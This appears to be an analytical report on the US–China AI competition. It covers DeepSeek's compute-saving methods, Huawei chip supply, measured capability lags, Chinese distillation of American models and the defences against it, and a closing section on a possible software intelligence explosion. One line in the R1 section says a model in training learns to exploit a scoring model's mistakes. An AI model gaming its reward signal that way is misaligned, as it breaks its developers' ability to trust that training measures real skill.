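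According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, Huawei also says that DeepSeek-V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips and that it expects developers to use its systems widely for training in 2027. The Blackwell fingerprint in V4-Flash is consistent with that training claim, because it identifies only the chip that created the starting weights.

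DeepSeek V5 will be a much better test. DeepSeek plans to make the Ascend 950 the main hardware for training it in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to anonymous industry sources quoted by a Chinese financial newspaper, and The Information had a similar report. The Wall Street Journal's sources said in November that training on Ascend had already started. These accounts are consistent if DeepSeek is now doing trial runs and will begin the main run next year. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of them.

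Huawei can probably supply enough chips to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Unemployment Labs estimated that the final training run took about 3,000 Blackwell chips, though it did not fully trust that number. At rated speeds, about 15,000 Ascend 950DTs would do the same work. Even a run ten times as large would need about 150,000, just under half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The larger uncertainty is whether so many Ascend chips can work together reliably for long enough to finish the run.

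If DeepSeek's V5 succeeds, other Chinese laboratories will have good reason to train on Huawei's Ascend chips too. They will compete with DeepSeek for a supply that Huawei cannot increase until it gets more memory.

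## Does DeepSeek's efficiency make up for fewer chips?

A country that cannot get many more chips can try to get more out of each one. DeepSeek is the best-known example. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, saying that the model performed about as well as the leading American models of the time and that the training run cost less than $6 million. Its methods save a great deal of compute, but DeepSeek publishes them, so American companies can use them on far more chips.

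### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights that uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets the model store a lot of knowledge while doing about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would need if it used every weight.

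The design also has drawbacks. Chips must hold all the weights in memory, including idle ones. If the router keeps picking the same few experts, the others learn little, so after each training step DeepSeek made the router slightly less likely to pick overloaded experts. Experts also sit on different chips, and in DeepSeek's cluster sending tokens between them took about as long as the arithmetic. The cluster consisted of H800s, which Nvidia had made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers and overlapped the communication with the arithmetic, so the chips spent very little time waiting.

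DeepSeek also reduced the memory that a conversation takes up. A model produces each token using numbers it has calculated for every earlier token, and it stores these numbers to avoid recalculating them. In a long conversation they fill the chip's memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the saving at up to 93.3%. This is especially useful in China, where the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip output.

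Finally, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. To keep rounding errors from building up and spoiling the training, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that one unusually large number could not ruin the precision of the rest, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

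### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and calculated the cost by assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's training run took about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the price of $2 per chip-hour is an assumption. At $4, the same run would cost $11 million.

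The $5.6 million total covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, since it is calculated by multiplying hours by a rental price. During post-training, V3 learned from the outputs of one of DeepSeek's own reasoning models, and the total presumably excludes the cost of building that model. The figure is therefore comparable with the cost of another company's final run, but not with a laboratory's annual budget.

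The cluster also had only 2,048 chips, less than a thousandth of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk later counted in China. This fits RAND's point that it is hard to deprive a single training run of chips.

### Reinforcement learning in R1

OpenAI had already shown that a model does better on hard problems if it reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek published its own way of training such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with V3's pre-trained version and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the program rewarded each answer for being correct and in the right format. The training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

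advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Ignoring any reward for format, each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting the size of each adjustment.

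After 10,400 such steps, an experimental version of R1 raised its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had not shown it any worked solutions. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. It sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer, so DeepSeek added training stages to produce R1 itself.

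The method took little compute. Its 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million answers. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, they came to 27 billion tokens, about 1/550 of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. Each of these tokens takes more compute than a pre-training token, because the model has to write it before learning from it, but the total is still far less than pre-training took.

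However, the method needs answers that a program can check. DeepSeek avoided using another AI model to score reasoning, because a model in training learns to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. Long answers also take more computing power each time someone uses the model.

Training models through practice also takes more compute once laboratories find that it works. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the paper on DeepSeek's September 2026 model, reports that in post-training the company improved its data and steadily increased the number of tasks and practice attempts, but used no new algorithm. American laboratories have also shifted much of their compute to post-training, and a laboratory with more chips can run more practice.

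### V4 and after

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduced a large model, V4-Pro, and a small one, V4-Flash. The last column below is the number of weights used per token times the number of training tokens, a rough indication of how much computation pre-training took.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training arithmetic (V3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 1 |
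| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 0.8 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 3 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 1.3 |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro came about a year and a half after V3 and took about three times as much computation to pre-train. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured for frontier training runs, the increase would have been about elevenfold. The comparison is imperfect because pre-training has become a smaller part of model development everywhere, but DeepSeek seems to have been unable or unwilling to scale up as fast as the American companies.

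DeepSeek has improved its methods instead. In its own tests, the pre-trained version of V4.1-Flash matched that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the pre-training arithmetic by the rough measure above. DeepSeek credits better data as well as better design. The paper includes no outside test of the claim.

The savings in running the models are larger. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, a quarter as much as V4-Flash, so a million-token conversation takes a little under a gigabyte plus a small fixed amount. These savings let China serve more users, or run more copies of a model, with the memory it has.

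DeepSeek says its models still trail the best American ones in some areas. It put V4-Pro's reasoning three to six months behind them. It says V4.1-Flash matches them on most tests but still lags on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge and on work with images. It also calls V4.1-Flash a starting point for further scaling, so it plans to combine its efficient methods with more compute rather than rely on efficiency alone.

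### Who gains from a better method?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment produces a better model, including for the biggest investors.

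Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and someone finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient. The table shows each side's effective compute, which is the amount it would need to train the same model with the old method.

| Who can use the new method | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10 | 10 times |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times |
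| Only the leader | 1,000 | 10 | 100 times |
| Only the follower | 100 | 100 | none |

If the leader and the follower both use a more efficient method, the follower reaches the leader's old position. This can look like catching up, but the leader has also advanced. For example, the follower gains a capability that needs 100 units of computing power, while only the leader gains one that needs 500. Pilz and colleagues add that some capabilities appear fairly suddenly once a model passes a certain level of performance. Until the follower's model passes that level too, the leader has no competition in those capabilities.

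Their simplest model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone learns of new methods at once. They say both assumptions understate the leaders' advantage in practice. The largest developers have raised their spending fastest and have stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Such methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs, and independent discovery by other laboratories.

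American laboratories therefore benefit more from the exchange, because they can read DeepSeek's papers while keeping their own discoveries secret. The Chinese laboratories' openness may not last, since Anthropic says they have begun to keep their best models closed.

### How fast do methods improve?

Pilz and colleagues collected several estimates, all of which end by 2022. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from their totals. The last row comes from a Stanford estimate, cited in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), of the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model.

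| What became cheaper | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to train an image classifier to the 2012 standard | 2012–2019 | about 43-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Compute to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy | 2012–2022 | doubled every nine months | 2.5-fold |
| Cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy | 2017–2021 | about 200-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 | 2020–2022 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
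| Price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 | November 2022–October 2024 | over 280-fold | about 19-fold |

The two training-cost rows reflect cheaper chips as well as better methods. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar roughly every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Dividing by 1.4 leaves a gain from methods of 2.2-fold a year for GPT-3 and 2.7-fold for the image classifier. These are close to the 2.5-fold in the second row, so 2- to 3-fold a year is a reasonable guess for methods alone. The figures are old and mostly concern images, but if DeepSeek's tests are sound, V4.1-Flash improved on V4-Pro more than twofold within 2026, which gives no sign of a slowdown.

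The price of using a fixed level of capability fell much faster, halving about every three months. Better methods can lower prices, but so can better chips, smaller models and competition between sellers. The fall is also weak evidence about the frontier, because by October 2024 a model like GPT-3.5 was far from the best available. Lower prices help a follower that needs only older capabilities, such as a factory that wants to sort customer complaints, much more than they help anyone trying to be first to something new.

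Shared progress in methods does shorten the follower's delay, although it leaves the compute ratio alone. If the leader's compute grows *g*-fold a year and both sides' methods improve *a*-fold a year, effective compute grows *g* × *a*-fold. For a leader with *R* times the follower's compute:

capability lag in years = log(*R*) ÷ log(*g* × *a*)

With training compute growing fivefold a year, a tenfold gap in compute amounts to a lag of 17 months if training methods don't improve, or 11 months if they improve 2.5-fold a year in both countries. At that rate of improvement, a sixteenfold gap amounts to 13 months, which matches the Institute for Progress's estimate. The institute may have used different inputs, but a modest rate of shared progress is enough to produce its figure.

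If Chinese laboratories learned every method a year late, the 11-month lag would grow to 15. Secrecy can therefore lengthen the American lead by some months with no change in chip numbers. But Rodriguez estimates that the best Chinese models are less than seven months behind, so something besides shared methods, such as distillation, must be helping them.

### Does scarcity drive invention?

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips forces Chinese engineers to find better methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories work on efficiency "largely out of necessity". Chan (2026) gives examples beyond DeepSeek. Moonshot developed a form of attention that handles up to a million tokens with much less compute and memory, and designed one of its Kimi models to run on 4-bit numbers. Alibaba has also pushed hard to compress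 its models to 4-bit precision, though some research finds that very low precision makes models worse. Z.ai adopted a version of attention that DeepSeek invented.

More broadly, Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to other work, towards ways of saving compute, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a few weights. This is a correlation. ChatGPT came out a month after the controls, and its success gave laboratories everywhere a reason to study more efficient ways of running models. The number of papers on a subject also does not measure how good the resulting methods are.

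Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers copied open-source AI projects to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for projects linked to the United States. This suggests the controls encouraged Chinese developers to rely on open software, though using more open software doesn't necessarily mean inventing more.

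DeepSeek's work on the H800 is better evidence. The controls had slowed the links between these chips, and DeepSeek designed its training to work around that. An American laboratory with faster links had less reason to do this. But this kind of solution mainly makes up for the slow links. It brings the H800 closer to what an H100 does without much effort, and it cannot take the chip beyond its own peak speed.

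Anthropic replies that better algorithms are "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because finding them takes experiments. Anthropic doesn't measure how many more discoveries extra compute produces, but its claim fits what DeepSeek reports about its own work. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, each with about a trillion tokens. Training a model of V3's full size on a trillion tokens takes 180,000 chip-hours, or 7% of V3's pre-training run. The test models took less compute, but 8-bit training was one technique of many, and DeepSeek left all such experiments out of its $5.6 million cost figure.

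A chip shortage can also make a laboratory cautious. DeepSeek says it kept many already tested components in V4 to reduce risk, which made the design complicated. It also says it does not fully understand why two of its techniques for stable training work. A company with more spare chips could more easily have removed components one at a time to see which ones mattered.

Scarcity probably influences what laboratories look for, while the amount of compute they have affects how much they can search. A Chinese team can lead in a particular kind of efficiency, such as memory for long conversations, because it works harder on it. That does not mean a shortage makes a country better at AI research overall. Testing that broader claim would require knowing what American laboratories have found but not published. Without that knowledge, outsiders also cannot tell how many of DeepSeek's inventions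 were new to OpenAI or Google.

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, and that efficiency is one of several reasons Chinese labs have stayed close behind. He adds that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to human-level AI.

### When could efficiency put China ahead?

China could overtake the United States if one of its laboratories found a much better method and kept it secret. To cancel a tenfold compute gap, the method would have to be ten times as efficient as anything the Americans had. The whole field, improving efficiency 2.5-fold a year, takes about two and a half years to make that much progress. With the same compute gap, an exclusive threefold gain would still cut the 11-month lag to about 6 months.

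An efficiency gain might not have to stay secret for long, because V3's training took less than two months. A laboratory that told nobody until it had finished training could surprise its rivals. But American laboratories could then copy or rediscover the method and run it on ten times as many chips, so the Chinese lead would probably last months unless China could use the new model to stop them. DeepSeek's current habits also make such a secret unlikely, since it publishes its model weights and long descriptions of how it trained them. American laboratories are also at least as likely to make a large secret gain, because they can run more experiments.

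The compute gap would also matter less if extra compute stopped producing better models. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further investment has improved them little. Once the leader is near a ceiling, better methods barely improve its models but still help followers catch up.

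DeepSeek's two V4 models offer a small test of how much scale matters, because the company trained them in much the same way but used nearly four times as much pre-training arithmetic for Pro as for Flash. At their highest settings, Pro scored 80.6% and Flash 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, Pro scored 67.9% and Flash 56.9%. DeepSeek also found Flash clearly weaker on factual knowledge. Extra scale made almost no difference on one coding test but a large difference on harder work. Scores on a particular test often reach a ceiling, which can make a follower look as if it has caught up. Decisive AI would presumably involve tasks where nobody is near the ceiling yet.

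Even if training hit a ceiling for everyone, that would not put China ahead. Both sides would end up with similar models, but the side with more chips could run more copies or run them faster. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders near a ceiling to use this advantage for defence, though they warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may win anyway. They also note that where one side's gain is the other's loss, even a slightly better model can bring a large reward.

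## How far behind are Chinese models, and can they keep following closely?

By most measurements, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. With a tenfold shortage of compute, the expected lag would be about 11 months, even if both countries learned of every better training method at the same time. Chinese laboratories do better than that by repeating American results, which takes less compute than achieving them first. This has kept them close since 2023, but they have not yet taken the lead.

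### The measured lag

Epoch AI measures the lag by combining many models' scores on the same tests into its Capabilities Index and finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese score. It found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months in early 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

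The four-month figure probably understates the gap. The same comparison found an average gap of 8 points, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The two methods give different results because models improve in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that level, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 had still not matched it.

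The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April on nine sets of tasks in cyber security, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI (2026) then estimated a lag of about eight months with a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model *i* has an ability θ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δ:

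probability that the model solves the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The scale comes from estimating the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own test results suggested a lag of about two months, while CAISI's suggested eight. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4-Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can train on data that resembles a public test, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes buying such data as standard across much of the industry. CAISI also chose its tests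 before seeing any results, so its estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that on 70 narrow cyber security tests, two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed like American models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The gap was somewhat longer on harder tests that simulated attacks with many steps.

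Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did much worse than the American leaders on harder attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American leaders step 28.5. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it is already dangerous to small, badly defended networks.

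Other comparisons make the two countries look nearly equal. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, as Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports. But a small percentage gap can represent many months of progress if most models already score close to the maximum. In July, Kimi K3 also beat the best American models in a test of web-page design by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A follower can therefore lead in one skill while trailing overall.

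### Has the lag grown since July 2026?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably the closest China has come to matching American models. On 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published, it beat Claude Fable 5, the leading American model, on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In August, the research firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 60 each on its index and Claude Opus 5 at 63 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

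By late November the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 18 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method since the earlier comparison, so the rise from 3 points to 18 does not mean that the real gap grew sixfold. Some of the new tests, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up, were harder on Chinese models.

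Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate, made before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI found for open models early in the year, but about the same as the average since 2023. The lag has therefore probably grown since July, and most of the growth so far has returned it to that average.

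The measured lag also depends on the timing of releases. It grows whenever an American company releases a better model between Chinese flagship releases. If Chinese flagships come every twelve months instead of every six, the average lag will rise even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one. The delays that Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot expect would have this effect.

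When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", the Hindustan Times reported. The prediction was about Fable as it stood in June, so a Chinese laboratory could match that version and still be as far behind the newest American model as before. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Global Times in late November that the gap "could persist for quite some time".

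### Why the models are closer than the chips

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to racing cyclists who ride just behind a leader to avoid the wind. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation cuts about six and a half months from the 13-month lead that a sixteenfold compute advantage should give. That leaves a lag of about six and a half months, close to the one Epoch AI measured.

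The estimate of six and a half months rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's experiments in training other models on the outputs of R1. It also depends on the compute gap. If the gap is tenfold, following would explain only about four months. ChinaTalk argues that six and a half months is too low because distillation is only one of the ways China benefits from American progress.

Knowing that something can be done also helps followers catch up. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after the first one did. Once one laboratory has shown that a method works, others will spend heavily to reproduce it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. Several laboratories also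 built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1.

Repeating a result also costs less than reaching it first, because a follower can skip the experiments that failed. ChinaTalk adds that laboratories pay high prices for new practice tasks and specialist data, which the suppliers often sell to others for much less some months later. Ideas also spread through blog posts and conversations at parties in San Francisco.

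All of this needs people who can use the ideas, and even Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese laboratories "world-class".

In the LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what China produces at home and what it gets from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice tasks, espionage and the use of American models as research assistants. They focus on distillation because it may contribute a lot and because American companies can do something about it.

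### What distillation transfers

To distil a model, a laboratory sends it many questions and records the answers, along with the reasoning if the model shows it. The laboratory then trains its own model to produce the same text. This second model learns from worked solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error. American companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

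Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that distillation helps most with skills for which a laboratory has no training process of its own. Much distillation is more mundane, such as using a strong model to clean up existing data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose writer works at the AI company Zyphra and says that Zyphra distils models too, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point and that the large gains come from later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each laboratory has to do that training on its own chips.

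Anthropic's largest accusation of distillation concerns 151 million exchanges with its model Claude. At an illustrative 5,000 tokens each, they would total about 750 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, more than 40 times as many. Distillation can therefore save much of the work of post-training but very little pre-training compute.

Programming is the easiest skill to copy. A model that works on a developer's computer has to send commands to edit files and run tests, and anyone who pays for the model can record them. The copier can then run the resulting code to see which attempts succeeded and train on those. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of copying, concentrated on programming.

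Distilling a model teaches much less about things the model refuses to do. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models on cyber attacks, they switched off safeguards that are active in the public versions. A Chinese laboratory that distils a public version would therefore get fewer useful examples of such attacks. That could help explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at them, and the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as a possible reason. The compute shortage is another, and the tests cannot separate the two.

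### Accusations, denials and new defences

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it said broke its terms of service (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. Anthropic later accused people affiliated with Alibaba of holding another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September it added Zhipu and Xiaomi to the list and put the Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

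Feng reports that Moonshot denies Kimi K3 improved because of distillation and credits changes to the model's design. Several other leading Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress. The accusers are competitors whose account records outsiders cannot check. But Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" the country's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. Moonshot could have distilled Claude and still be right that a new design explains most of Kimi K3's gains.

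Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data as a result. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

These figures may overstate the effect on Chinese models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

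Kyle Chan told Feng that defences against distillation will affect Chinese laboratories sooner than the limits on rented chips, because the laboratories use distilled data to post-train smaller updates. The chip limits will have more effect on the large pre-training runs for new flagship models. He expects the gap to widen in the near term. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could reach nine months.

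A simple formula shows how the two pressures combine. Call *D* the lag that compute and shared methods would produce by themselves, and *s* the share of it that Chinese laboratories recover by following:

capability lag = *D* × (1 − *s*)

The table uses the growth rates from the efficiency section, which are fivefold a year for training compute and 2.5-fold a year for methods. The recovered shares are illustrative, though the Institute for Progress did estimate a half for distillation.

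| Compute gap | Half recovered | A quarter recovered | Nothing recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| Seventeenfold | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |

If following stays as easy as it was, widening the compute gap from tenfold to seventeenfold adds only a month or two to the lag. Defences that stopped all following would double the lag. The nine-month forecast roughly matches the table's figure for partly effective defences and a somewhat larger compute gap. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would need both nearly complete defences and a larger compute gap.

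### Can a follower pass the leader?

Following alone cannot put China ahead, because nobody can copy a model that does not exist yet. In the formula, the lag falls to zero only if *s* reaches 100%, and *s* cannot go higher. A follower also has less to copy as it gets closer. If a Chinese laboratory caught up, it would have to make its next advance with its own experiments and a fraction of its US rivals' compute.

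Staying close does make it easier to pass the leader in some other way. At the growth rates above, a laboratory seven months behind could catch up by using a secret method that made its training a little over four times as efficient. A laboratory 13 months behind would need a fifteenfold improvement. Neither is likely, but a fourfold improvement is much more plausible. Defences against distillation would therefore also reduce the risk from a Chinese breakthrough, because they would keep Chinese laboratories further behind.

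American laboratories could also slow down. ChinaTalk argues that this would shorten their lead less than most people assume, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute. By the same formula, giving up half their compute would reduce their lead by about three months. If they stopped completely, a Chinese laboratory could catch up within months by repeating their work, but it would then have nobody to follow.

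American companies could instead keep building better models without releasing the best ones, and to some extent they already do. Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months first, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, bringing it to about nine months.

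If American companies held every model back for another six months, the Chinese lag would almost disappear from public test scores. The real lag would stay about the same or grow, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model's outputs. They would still learn some of what was possible from rumours and from researchers who changed jobs. But a company that had built something close to decisive AI would have strong reasons to use it privately first, so its followers would be copying an older generation when the newest one mattered most.

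A follower also needs chips to use what it copies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it needs correspondingly more memory. Models that are cheaper to run help a little. CAISI found that V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven sets of tasks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices are only a rough guide to compute, but even a model that cost half as much to run would offset only a twofold shortage of chips, and China's shortage is probably eight- to tenfold.

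The case for the fast follower is strongest in ordinary uses, where a seven-month-old model is often good enough. Xiang thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Anthropic also warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and security services. How widely China could deploy its models depends on inference compute, which the November rule restricts along with training compute.

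## Would automated AI research widen or shrink the lead?

The lags in the last section are based on the assumption that the frontier keeps advancing at about its present pace. That pace may change, because AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. The first laboratory to automate most of that work could widen its lead, or its followers could adopt the same tools and narrow the gap.

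### The loop

A capable model can write training code, design experiments and find ways to run models with less computing power. Each improvement gives the laboratory a better model or lets its chips run more copies of its current one, and these models do the next round of research. If progress keeps accelerating this way on a roughly fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish it from two slower loops, in which AI designs better chips or helps to build more of them.

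The software loop speeds up only if discoveries multiply AI researchers faster than new discoveries get harder to find. The usual measure is *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Software quality means how much useful work a given set of chips can do.

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is an *r* of 1. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the research effort makes software 2.3 times as good (2 to the power 1.2), so the same chips supply 2.3 times as much AI research. Because research has more than doubled, the next round goes faster. If *r* is 0.7, software gets only 1.6 times as good, each round adds less than the one before, and the acceleration dies out.

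Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought that full automation of AI research could well pass this threshold. Davidson and Houlden built on that report in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, where they used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Because the middle value is so close to 1, a modest error in it could change whether an explosion is expected at all.

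*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways a better model helps research. Efficiency gains let each chip do more research, while capability gains shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. The paper assumes that research tasks depend on one another, so the tasks left to people hold back the rest. It does not address whether a shortage of chips for experiments could stop the cycle of AI improving AI research, which is the more important question for China.

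### The dispute over compute

Human and AI researchers both need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Chinese companies have similar ratios. If reasoning cannot replace those experiments, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips.

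Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, progress hits a ceiling that only more compute can raise.

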